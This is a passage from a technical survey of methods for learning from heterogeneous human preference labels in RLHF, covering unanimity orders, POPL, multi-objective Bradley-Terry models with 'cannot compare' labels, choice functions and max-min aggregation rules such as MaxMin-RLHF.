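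$\tau$ also does not measure unanimity. If half the raters choose $y$ every time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.16 even though everyone leans towards $y$. If 2% of raters firmly prefer $z$ and the rest firmly prefer $y$, $\tau$ is only 0.08, so a developer who treats disagreement below 0.15 as noise would overrule that minority. The unanimity order depends on the most opposed rater, who may have little effect on the variance in a large panel.

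### What single comparisons reveal about utilities

Anonymous labels also do not determine average utility, as Procaccia and colleagues showed for the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends this result to other continuous models of choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, $y$ wins 60% of comparisons with $z$ if its utility is 0.41 higher than $z$'s for every rater. It also wins 60% if its utility is 1.38 higher for three quarters of the raters and 6 lower for the rest. Average utility is higher for $y$ in the first case and for $z$ in the second.

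The same problem affects rules that favor equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The average is the same, but an egalitarian rule favors the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which response such a rule should choose, because an even split between strong preferences produces the same labels as general indifference.

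This impossibility has an important exception. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that every rater's weight vector $\theta$ has length 1. They also assume that the developer can generate pairs whose features differ in any direction $q$. One comparison per rater is then enough to identify average utility. A rater accepts the change $q$ when $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$. Averaged over all directions, the changes that a rater accepts point along the rater's own weight vector:

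$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\, q\big] = c_d\, \theta.$$

The parts of $q$ at right angles to $\theta$ cancel out, and the constant $c_d$ is the same for every rater. The developer can therefore ask a different person about each direction, average the accepted changes, and divide by $c_d$ to get the average weight vector. The number of raters needed grows in proportion to $d$.

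Scaling every rater's weight vector to length 1 puts the raters on a common scale by convention, much as relative utilitarianism does. Equal lengths therefore don't show that the raters care equally.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine how widely preferences vary. If half the raters have weights close to $\theta$ and the other half have weights close to $-\theta$, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of weight vectors. One comparison per rater is also enough if it is graded, meaning that raters report only whether they prefer one response by more than a set amount. This holds for almost every choice of that amount.

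The distribution is much easier to identify in principle than to estimate. Learning its average and spread from two comparisons per rater takes a number of raters roughly proportional to $d$. The known guarantees are far weaker for finer details. With ten features, the bound for the fourth moment, which describes how heavy the distribution's extremes are, contains a factor of $11^{14}$, about 400 trillion. That factor falls to 100 if each rater answers four comparisons.

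*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution and proves that pairwise choices can't reveal how they are correlated. It proposes asking people to choose the best of three options instead. For example, suppose A, B and C each win half their comparisons with the others. B will win about half of the three-way choices if C is a near-copy of A and people who like one also like the other, but a third if tastes for all three are independent.

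A developer who knew the full distribution of raters' weight vectors could work out which preferences everyone shares. But a finite sample can miss a rare type of rater whose objection would remove a ranking. And if the weight vectors cover every direction, even if very few raters hold some of them, the order can't rank any two responses with different features. A unanimity order for a whole population therefore has to ignore objections from less than some minimum share of raters.

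### Unanimous labels and average utility

One might expect pairs with unanimous labels to reveal the unanimity order, but under the Bradley–Terry model they reveal average utility. Let $\Delta_i$ be rater $i$'s utility for $y$ minus that for $z$. If the raters choose independently,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } z)} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = \exp\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big).$$

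In the story example, the three raters' differences for A over B are 6, −6 and −1. Noise alone will lead all three to give the same label, but only about once in 400 attempts, and that label will favor B 2.7 times as often as A.

Shirali and colleagues use this fact to train a policy directly from comparisons. Their loss requires a label from every type of rater on each pair and ignores pairs on which the labels differ. With unlimited data, it leads to the policy that maximizes average utility. They also prove that with more than three types, no loss of this general kind can use the pairs with differing labels and still have that guarantee.

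Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on one random rater's label per pair agreed with the average utilities on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. To get those labels, they sampled the three raters' answers repeatedly until they matched, which would be expensive with real people. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, which can use every label. These models would also let a developer check directly whether the types agree.

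### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover a set of reward functions without knowing who gave which label. Their method, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), treats every comparison as a separate objective. A candidate reward function passes a comparison if it gives the chosen response the higher score. The method looks for undominated candidates, meaning that no other candidate passes everything they pass and more. It works as follows:

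1. Generate a population of random candidates.
2. Put all the comparisons in a random order.
3. Go through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that pass. If no remaining candidate passes a comparison, skip it.
4. Stop when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. If several remain, pick one at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random orders until there is a full new population. The same candidate can win more than once.
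6. Add a little random noise to each selected candidate and start again from step 2, for a set number of rounds or until performance stops improving.

Steps 2 to 4 are called lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. Suppose the population consists of the three raters' utility functions for the short story. Rater 1's function ranks the disputed responses A > C > B, rater 2's ranks them B > C > A, and rater 3's ranks them B > A > C. If the first comparison favors A over B, only rater 1's function survives. If the first favors B over A and the next favors C over A, only rater 2's survives. With one label from each rater on each of the three disputed pairs, selection picks the functions of raters 1, 2 and 3 about 30%, 26% and 44% of the time, whereas a single fitted score would keep only one ranking.

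Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues offer a proof that, with noiseless labels, the best policy for each group of like-minded raters is undominated. The argument appears to require every group to have judged the same pairs. If rater 1 judges only A against D and prefers A, and rater 2 judges only B against C and prefers B, a function that ranks A over D and B over C matches both labels. If rater 1 would have preferred C to B, rater 1's true utilities match only the first label, so the function dominates those utilities.

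Selection also chooses only from functions already in the population, so a function outside the population may dominate the ones it picks. Random noise adds new candidates in each round, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues leave open when the final set is undominated among all possible functions.

POPL can combine labels from different people, which is a more serious problem for a unanimity order. Suppose group 1 gains 3 points from each unit of formality and loses 1 from each unit of length, while group 2 loses 1 from formality and gains 3 from length. Both groups gain 2 points when a response becomes one unit more formal and one unit longer. If labels favoring a less formal response and labels favoring a shorter one come first in the random order, the surviving candidates penalize both features, which neither group does, and so they reverse a preference that both groups share.

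Adding a comparison on which both groups agree doesn't prevent this. By the time selection reaches that comparison, all the surviving candidates fail it, so the algorithm skips it. If the developer then used the final population as a utility set, these invented functions would remove a ranking that everyone shares. Recording which rater gave each label would avoid this, because no single rater gave both of the labels that produced these functions.

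Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, two equally common groups judged numbers. Both groups valued numbers below 0.8 at face value, but the first valued higher numbers at twice their face value and the second valued them at zero. After 100 rounds with 100 candidates, POPL had found a suitable function for each group. The comparison method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REx), samples many reward functions that fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. It found a suitable function only for the first group.

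The next two experiments learned policies directly. In a grid world where one group wanted an agent to use the top door and the other wanted it to use the bottom door, POPL found policies for both groups, while a baseline that trained 500 policies separately found policies for only one group. On simulated robot tasks where one group valued speed and the other valued safety, POPL tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises across ten runs.

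The fourth used human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the data given to the methods did not identify which labels were which. The researchers refitted the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 candidates and 100 rounds, and kept 100 of the resulting functions. They measured how often each method scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt. The cautious versions score each response by a low percentile of its possible rewards instead of the average.

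| Method | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmful answer preferred, cautious | Helpfulness accuracy, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Distribution of scores, normal | 30.5% | 68.4% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distribution of scores, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

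POPL preferred harmful answers least often when each method used its average score. Among the cautious versions, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which models scores as a categorical distribution, did slightly better than POPL on both measures. The results suggest that POPL can preserve conflicting criteria that a single score would merge. But each experiment involved only two groups or criteria, and none tested whether the learned functions agree on the pairs where the raters agree.

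## Learning several utilities from labels that allow "cannot compare"

A single rater can face the same conflicts as a panel. In the example of feedback on a weak short story, suppose one rater judges responses by candour and encouragement. The blunt response A scores 3 points higher than the encouraging response B on candour and 2 points lower on encouragement. If the rater prefers one response to another only when it is at least as good on both criteria, A and B are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that criteria here correspond to raters, and dominance on every criterion corresponds to unanimity.

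Standard methods either make this rater pick a response anyway or treat a refusal as an error and discard the pair. A developer could instead let the rater answer "cannot compare" and learn from that answer too.

### What people do when they can decline to choose

The "cannot compare" label is useful only if people give it when their criteria conflict. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, reported that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. Dhar (1997) linked deferral to small differences in attractiveness and found that the effect shrank once people had practised making trade-offs. More recently, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total that cast doubt on the link between conflict and deferral. A developer therefore can't assume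 that "cannot compare" always marks a conflict between criteria.

There is some evidence that people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could defer the choice for a small fee. Across two experiments with 282 participants, 71% of those who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

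People who defer also make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. The gap was widest among people who had described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire, of whom 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall difference.

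### How a forced choice resembles an error

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how forced choices mislead a learner. They suppose that a person with two utilities settles a conflict by weighting them, and that the weight on the first utility varies a little from one choice to the next. It follows a beta distribution with mean $t$ and a large strength $s$, where a larger $s$ means less variation. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the leads of $x$ over $y$ on the two criteria, then

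$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With equal average weights and $s = 25$, the rater in the story example picks A 84% of the time and B 16%. If A instead led by 3 points on candour and 1 on encouragement, every weight would favor A, and the rater would always pick it.

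A learner that assumes a single utility will treat the switching as error, even though the rater's view of each criterion never changed. Conflict between criteria may explain some of the answers that changed after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The Bradley–Terry model fits such switching poorly because its error rate depends on the difference in scores, whereas the rate of switching depends on how sharply the criteria conflict.

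Benavoli and colleagues mainly study an AI assistant that learns a person's utilities and can defer to them. If the person seems error-prone and the assistant ignores its own uncertainty about the utilities, deferring is never its best option. Letting the person answer "cannot compare" removes this problem for a rational person, but not for one who actually makes errors.

The argument depends on the weights varying. If a rater used the same weights every time, a single score could fit all their choices, and those choices would contain no evidence that the criteria had ever conflicted.

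### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

Drago and colleagues give the rater four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the rater cannot compare them. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has $d$ utilities, one per criterion, and that the developer knows $d$. (As Drago, Mussi and Metelli note in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, finding the order dimension instead would be NP-hard.)

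Let $\Delta_j$ be the first option's lead on criterion $j$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average lead. Each label has a score:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12 \sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha,$$

$$h_{\text{cannot}} = \gamma \sqrt{\sum_j (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^2} + \beta.$$

The probability of a label is proportional to $e^h$. The square root measures dispersion, or how unequal the leads are, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rater reacts to it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the rater answers "equally good" and "cannot compare". With one criterion and only the first two labels, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

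In their experiment, Drago and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. For A against B, the leads are 3 and −2, which gives the four labels scores of 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 1.77. The most likely label is "cannot compare", with a probability of 54%. The table adds four other pairs.

| Leads on the two criteria | First better | Second better | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
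| 3 and −2 | 15% | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| 3 and 2 | 74% | <1% | 17% | 9% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 5 and 0 | 58% | <1% | 13% | 28% |
| 10 and −1 | 64% | <1% | 2% | 35% |

Dispersion ignores the signs of the leads, so the model's labels only loosely follow dominance. With leads of 5 and 0, the first option dominates, yet the rater answers "cannot compare" 28% of the time. With leads of 10 and −1, the criteria conflict, yet the rater usually prefers the first option. At this value of $\gamma$, a preference becomes more likely than "cannot compare" once the gain is about six times the loss. People may well make such trade-offs, but if they do, a developer can't infer the partial order directly from the most common label.

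Drago and colleagues require any such model to make "equally good" the most likely label when all the leads are zero. If the leads are equal in size and grow without limit, the most likely label must be a preference when they all have the same sign and "cannot compare" otherwise. The researchers would also like a preference to be more likely than "cannot compare" whenever one option dominates.

With four or more criteria, their model can't meet all of these requirements. Suppose there are four criteria and one option leads by $x$ on three of them and trails by $x$ on the fourth. Its preference score is $x$ and the dispersion is $1.73x$, so "cannot compare" wins for large $x$ only if $\gamma$ is above 0.577. If the option instead leads by $x$ on one criterion and ties on the rest, its preference score is $0.5x$ and the dispersion is $0.866x$, so the preference wins only if $\gamma$ is below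 0.577. If each criterion stands for a rater, the model can meet all the requirements only for panels of two or three.

### Why the loss is not convex

Developers would fit this model by minimizing $-\log P(\text{label})$ over the data. When that loss is convex (bowl-shaped), moving downhill leads to its lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that behaves as required in the extreme cases has a convex loss.

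In their own model, the loss for the label "cannot compare" is not convex, because it is higher halfway between two points than at either of them. The loss is 0.45 when the leads are 3 and −3, and also when they are −3 and 3, but it is 1.74 at the midpoint, where both leads are 0.

The general proof considers leads of $x$ and $-x$ on two criteria, for every value of $x$. (With more criteria, any mix of signs works the same way.)

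1. "Cannot compare" must be the most likely of the four labels as $x$ goes to plus or minus infinity, so its probability stays above 1/4 and its loss has a finite limit in both directions. A convex function with finite limits in both directions is constant, so this label has some constant probability $p$.
2. At $x = 0$, "equally good" must be likelier than "cannot compare", so $p$ is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero in both directions. If it had a positive limit in one direction, convexity would make that limit its highest value anywhere on the line. But the limit is below $p$, and the probability at $x = 0$ is above $p$.
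4. In each direction, the two preference labels therefore share the remaining $1 - p$. Neither can exceed $p$, so each keeps at least $1 - 2p$, which is positive. By the argument in step 1, both are constant.
5. All four probabilities are then constant, and "equally good" has probability zero everywhere. This contradicts step 2.

Training can therefore stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a distant solution fits better. With two criteria, Drago and colleagues can find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three or more open. Bianconi's earlier thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, compares three models that lack some of the required behavior but are easier to optimize.

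### How many labels the model needs

The guarantee for a local minimum assumes that each utility is a weighted sum of $k$ known features and that the $N$ labels really come from the model. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the KL divergence between the true and fitted label distributions is at most of order

$$\gamma R \Lambda \sqrt{dk}\,\left(P(\text{cannot compare}) + d\,\sqrt{\frac{k \log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

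ignoring logarithmic factors. $R$ limits the size of the parameters and $\Lambda$ the size of the feature differences.

Collecting four times as many labels halves the second term in the brackets. The first term doesn't shrink, because it depends on how often the rater answers "cannot compare". The guarantee is therefore weakest for data full of conflicts, where the "cannot compare" label is most useful. This is only an upper bound, so a fitted model may do much better. The first term disappears if training finds the global minimum.

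### Which utilities the labels can identify

Even exact label probabilities do not always determine the utilities. The odds of "first better" against "second better" are $e^{\sum_j \Delta_j}$, which determines the sum of the leads $\Delta_j$. The probability of "cannot compare" then determines only the product of $\gamma$ and the dispersion.

Drago and colleagues prove that this is all that can be learned about the utilities from the labels. The sum of the utilities is always identified up to a constant. If there are two utilities, they are identified individually up to swapping them and rescaling the conflict between them. With three or more, a continuous family of rotations and reflections also leaves every label probability unchanged. Even this much identification requires data with at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences for $k$ features, or about half a million for 1,000 features.

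The unknown scale can change the partial order. Doubling $\gamma$ while halving each lead's distance from the average leaves all the label probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to pick a value for $\gamma$. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the developer picks 0.7. True leads of 5 and −0.5 then become fitted leads of 4.21 and 0.29. Because both fitted leads are positive, the fitted order ranks a pair that the rater finds incomparable.

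With three criteria, the order can be wrong even if the developer knows $\gamma$. Replacing each utility with twice the average of the three minus that utility preserves the sum and the dispersion for every pair, so the developer could not distinguish the new utilities from the old ones with any amount of data. But if the first option leads by 3, 0 and 0, and so dominates, the replacement changes its leads to −1, 2 and 2, and the criteria conflict. With two criteria, the same replacement only swaps the utilities, which leaves the order unchanged.

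Raters could remove the ambiguity by comparing options on each criterion separately, or by using weights the developer specifies. Drago and colleagues avoid these methods because both require more of the rater.

### Recovering undominated policies

A developer who only wants an undominated policy needs less information than one who wants the whole order. The policy that maximizes the average of the learned utilities also maximizes the average of the true ones, whatever the number of criteria. Finding this policy doesn't require the "cannot compare" labels. Among the pairs where the rater states a preference, the first option wins with probability $\sigma(\sum_j \Delta_j)$, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to those pairs would recover the same average. The "cannot compare" labels matter for finding policies that favor some criteria over others.

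With two criteria, if the developer's $\gamma$ is at least as large as the true value, any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the learned utilities also maximizes some weighted sum of the true ones. But if $\gamma$ is larger than the true value, the learned utilities cover a narrower range of true weights. For example, if the developer uses 0.7 when the true value is 0.5, weights from 0 to 1 on a learned utility correspond to weights from 0.14 to 0.86 on the true one. The developer may then miss policies that strongly favor one criterion.

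With three criteria, weights within Euclidean distance $1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.41$ of equal weights still give undominated policies. More lopsided weights can give a dominated policy, but no alternative is better on all three criteria by more than $B/4$, where $B$ is the largest difference that a change of policy can make to any one criterion.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in GridWorld, a simulated 5 × 5 grid. In the version with two criteria, an agent earns rewards for being at a target in the bottom-right corner and for being near the top row, so it can't do well on both at once. The researchers used their own model to generate labels for 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths, fixed $\gamma$ at its true value, and repeated the experiment ten times. The fitted rewards for the target were almost exactly right, and those for the top row had the right pattern.

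When the researchers added a third criterion, avoiding cells next to obstacles, the fitted utilities mixed the criteria. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two utilities, and the utility for the top row included a reward at the target. The theorem predicts this kind of mixing. The labels came from the same model that the researchers fitted, so the experiment can't show whether people label pairs this way.

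### Learning from sets of acceptable options

Raters can also report incomparability by choosing more than one option. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) studies people who select every option they find acceptable from a set. The method assumes the person has several hidden utilities and selects the undominated options. The person doesn't have to say which option beats a rejected one, which makes the task easier, but the learner has to infer more as the sets get larger.

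Each utility starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar options similar values. For a pair $x$ and $y$, the model then uses

$$P(\text{only } x) = \prod_j \Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta_j}{\nu}\Big), \qquad P(\text{both}) = 1 - \prod_j \Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta_j}{\nu}\Big) - \prod_j \Phi\Big(\frac{-\Delta_j}{\nu}\Big),$$

where $\nu$ is the amount of noise.

These formulas also describe a panel in which each utility belongs to a different rater and the raters choose with independent noise. The first formula is then the chance that they all pick $x$, and the second is the chance that they split. A developer could therefore fit this model to records that show only whether a small panel was unanimous and, if so, which response it picked.

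Here a large gain can't make up for a loss. With $\nu = 1$ and leads of 10 and −1, the person selects both options 84% of the time, whereas a rater in the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model would answer "cannot compare" 35% of the time. The formulas also distinguish the two sets of leads that the other model does not distinguish. The person selects only the first option 25% of the time when the leads are 3, 0 and 0, and 15% when they are −1, 2 and 2.

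This suggests that the ambiguity over rotations comes from measuring conflict by dispersion, not from the extra label itself. Drago and colleagues instead conjecture that four labels intrinsically limit how many criteria anyone can identify.

The choice-function model's loss isn't convex either. When both options are selected, the loss is lower for leads of 3 and −3, or −3 and 3, than for their midpoint, two zeros. The model also assumes that no two options are equally good, so it can't distinguish ties from conflicts.

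Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga tested the choice-function model on five datasets that record three measured outputs for each item, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of manufactured parts. They treated the outputs as utilities and worked out which item in each pair an ideal chooser would select. Three other methods needed a winner for every pair, so when the outputs conflicted, the researchers chose one by majority of the three outputs or by a coin flip. The table compares the accuracy of the choice-function model with that of the best of those three methods.

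| Dataset | Choice-function model | Forced choice, majority | Forced choice, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The choice-function model was more accurate on four of the five datasets under the majority rule, and on all five under coin flips. The coin-flip result is less impressive than it looks, because no method can predict a coin flip. The comparison under the majority rule is fairer, but the methods still had to predict different things, and none of the choices came from people.

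The method can also estimate how many utilities it needs. The researchers added utilities one at a time until the predicted fit to held-out choices stopped improving, which gave the correct number, three, on every dataset. In a separate simulation, adding more utilities than necessary did not reduce accuracy. The method was significantly more accurate than an earlier neural network on ten simulated benchmark problems, where the network often failed to find utilities consistent even with its training data.

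### Lexicographic utilities

Several utilities can also give a complete ranking without weights. A lexicographic order compares options on the most important utility and uses the next one only to break ties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon recommend this for instructions to shut down an AI system, so that no gain on a task could justify ignoring them. However, the order violates continuity and settles every conflict in favor of the most important utility, so if the utilities belonged to different raters, the first rater would be a dictator.

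## Choosing a policy when the order leaves options unranked

A deployed model has to write something even when the unanimity order doesn't rank its best options, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Different rules give different answers for the weak short story.

| Option | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B (encouraging) | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
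| C (hedging) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D (misreads) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A with probability 5/12, B with 7/12 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.58 | 5.5 |

### Undominated options and weighted sums

The most permissive rule lets the developer pick any undominated option. Among single responses, that means A, B or C. If lotteries are also available, C is dominated because all three raters prefer an even mix of A and B to it, which leaves A, B and mixes of the two. An app could apply this rule by showing the user both A and B. With a large panel, though, nearly every competent response would be undominated, so the rule would exclude very little.

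Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility. A is best for rater 1 and B for raters 2 and 3, so this rule excludes C even without lotteries. Under both rules, a developer who narrows down part of a list first, then compares the remaining options with the rest, gets the same set as by comparing everything at once.

A developer can also look for undominated options by trying many weightings of the raters and maximizing each weighted sum. In the example, A scores higher than B when $6w_1 > 6w_2 + w_3$, and lower when the inequality is reversed. Mixes of A and B maximize the sum only when the two sides are equal, and then every mix does equally well. A sweep over the weights therefore finds A and B but doesn't single out any mix of them.

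With a KL penalty, the policy trained on equal weights still produces both A and B, and it favors B more as the penalty weakens. Any compromise comes from the starting model's output probabilities and the strength of the penalty, not from a decision about how to treat the raters.

### Keeping the current policy unless everyone gains

A more cautious developer might keep the current policy until someone proposes a change that benefits every rater. Suppose the current policy writes D and the first proposal is C. All three raters gain, so the developer accepts. Rater 2 then vetoes a switch to A, and rater 1 vetoes a switch to B. An even mix of A and B gives the raters 6, 5 and 5.5 points, which is better than C for all of them, so the developer accepts it.

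If the first proposal had been A, all three raters would also have gained. But rater 1 would then have vetoed every later proposal, including the even mix. The final policy therefore depends on the order of the proposals, which gives a lot of power to whoever chooses that order. The rule also protects any rater who likes the starting policy, however much the others would gain from a change.

### Maximizing the lowest utility

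The max-min rule picks the option whose lowest utility is highest. Among single responses, it picks C. For a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected utilities of raters 1, 2 and 3 are $3+6p$, $8-6p$ and $6-p$. The first two are equal at $p = 5/12$, where every rater's expected utility is at least 5.5. No lottery can do better, because the average utility of raters 1 and 2 is at most 5.5 for every response.

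This argument works because the best max-min policy also maximizes a particular weighted sum. If $U_i(\pi)$ is rater $i$'s expected utility under policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_\pi \min_i U_i(\pi) \;=\; \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\, U_i(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the example, the weights are ½, ½ and 0. *MPO* (2025) makes the same connection for language models, where minimizing the weighted-sum objective over the weights gives the max-min objective. The developer doesn't have to choose the weights, but has to accept the ones that the raters' utilities imply. Here they ignore rater 3.

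The max-min rule also depends heavily on how the developer measures utility. Doubling rater 1's utilities moved A to the top of the average ranking, but under max-min the same change makes the developer write B every time, because rater 1 no longer looks badly off. Subtracting 4 points from all of rater 1's original utilities raises the share of A from 5/12 to 3/4, although this shift would not change the ranking under a sum with fixed weights.

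### Danan's max-min and two-stage rules

Danan derives a more general max-min rule from axioms. As shown earlier, a ranking that treats panels of undecided raters consistently can't satisfy both completeness and the independence axiom. The ranking from Danan's weight sets is incomplete, while the max-min ranking is complete but satisfies only part of the independence axiom.

Call an option egalitarian if it has the same utility for every rater. Danan requires independence only when the developer mixes two options with an egalitarian one, which shrinks and shifts everyone's utilities in the same way. Danan also requires inequality aversion, meaning that when two options tie, an even mix of them is at least as good as either. Together with completeness, Pareto preference, independence of irrelevant alternatives, continuity and non-triviality, these conditions hold exactly when the collective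 ranking maximizes

$$V(x) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_i \theta_i \min_{u_i \in \mathcal{U}_i} u_i(x)$$

for some closed and convex weight set $\Theta$. Each option gets its score under the least favorable acceptable weighting, and an undecided rater counts at the lowest utility that rater considers possible.

If $\Theta$ contains every weighting, $V$ is the lowest utility any rater on the panel assigns, and C comes first among single responses. If every rater must have a weight of at least 0.3, B scores 5.4, A 5.0, C 4.3 and D 1.9, so B comes first and C drops to third. The 5/12 mix is the best lottery in both cases.

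Danan also suggests using two rankings. The developer could consult a partial order first and turn to a complete ranking only where the partial order has a gap. The partial order satisfies independence, which keeps its guidance coherent, and the complete ranking can guide every decision. To link the two stages, Danan requires the complete ranking to respect every ranking in the partial order and to favor an egalitarian option whenever the partial order doesn't rank the alternative at least as high. With the other axioms, these conditions force both stages to use the same weight set. The first stage requires all the weightings to agree, and the second maximizes $V$.

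The condition about egalitarian options makes the second stage very cautious. Suppose a bland response is worth 4.5 points to every rater. The unanimity order doesn't rank it against B, so the developer must choose the bland response, although B averages 5.67. Danan's weaker version of the condition allows less caution. With every weighting acceptable and decisive raters, an option's score becomes

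$$\alpha \cdot (\text{lowest utility}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{highest utility}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

C ranks first among the four responses if $\alpha$ is above 3/4, B if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and A if it is below 1/2. The axioms don't determine $\alpha$, so the developer could justify any of the three undominated responses.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to groups of raters. The groups don't have to be specified in advance, but the method requires a record of who gave each label and the number of groups to look for.

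1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's labels.
3. Refit each reward model to the labels of the raters assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.
4. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with a KL penalty, and repeat from step 4 for a set number of rounds.

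They motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. It concerns the gap between how well the trained policy serves a group and how well a policy trained only for that group would serve it. If the group makes up a share $\eta$ of the raters, the gap is at least

$$c\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $c$ depends on the features and the KL penalty. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the worst guarantee. (The outline of the proof squares the difference between the reward functions, which suggests that $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$ should be squared too. The bound would still grow as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.)

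The theorem is weaker evidence against single rewards than its name suggests. It shows that when two groups have different best policies, any shared policy, including a max-min policy, is worse for at least one group than that group's own best policy. The max-min rule is one way to divide this loss between the groups.

In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared much about the quality the other preferred. The unanimity order would already rank a short, positive review above a long, negative one.

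A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters from three pairs of groups with different tastes. The grouping steps placed every rater in the correct group after four rounds. On the first pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% and 42%. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The larger group comes first in each cell.

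| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

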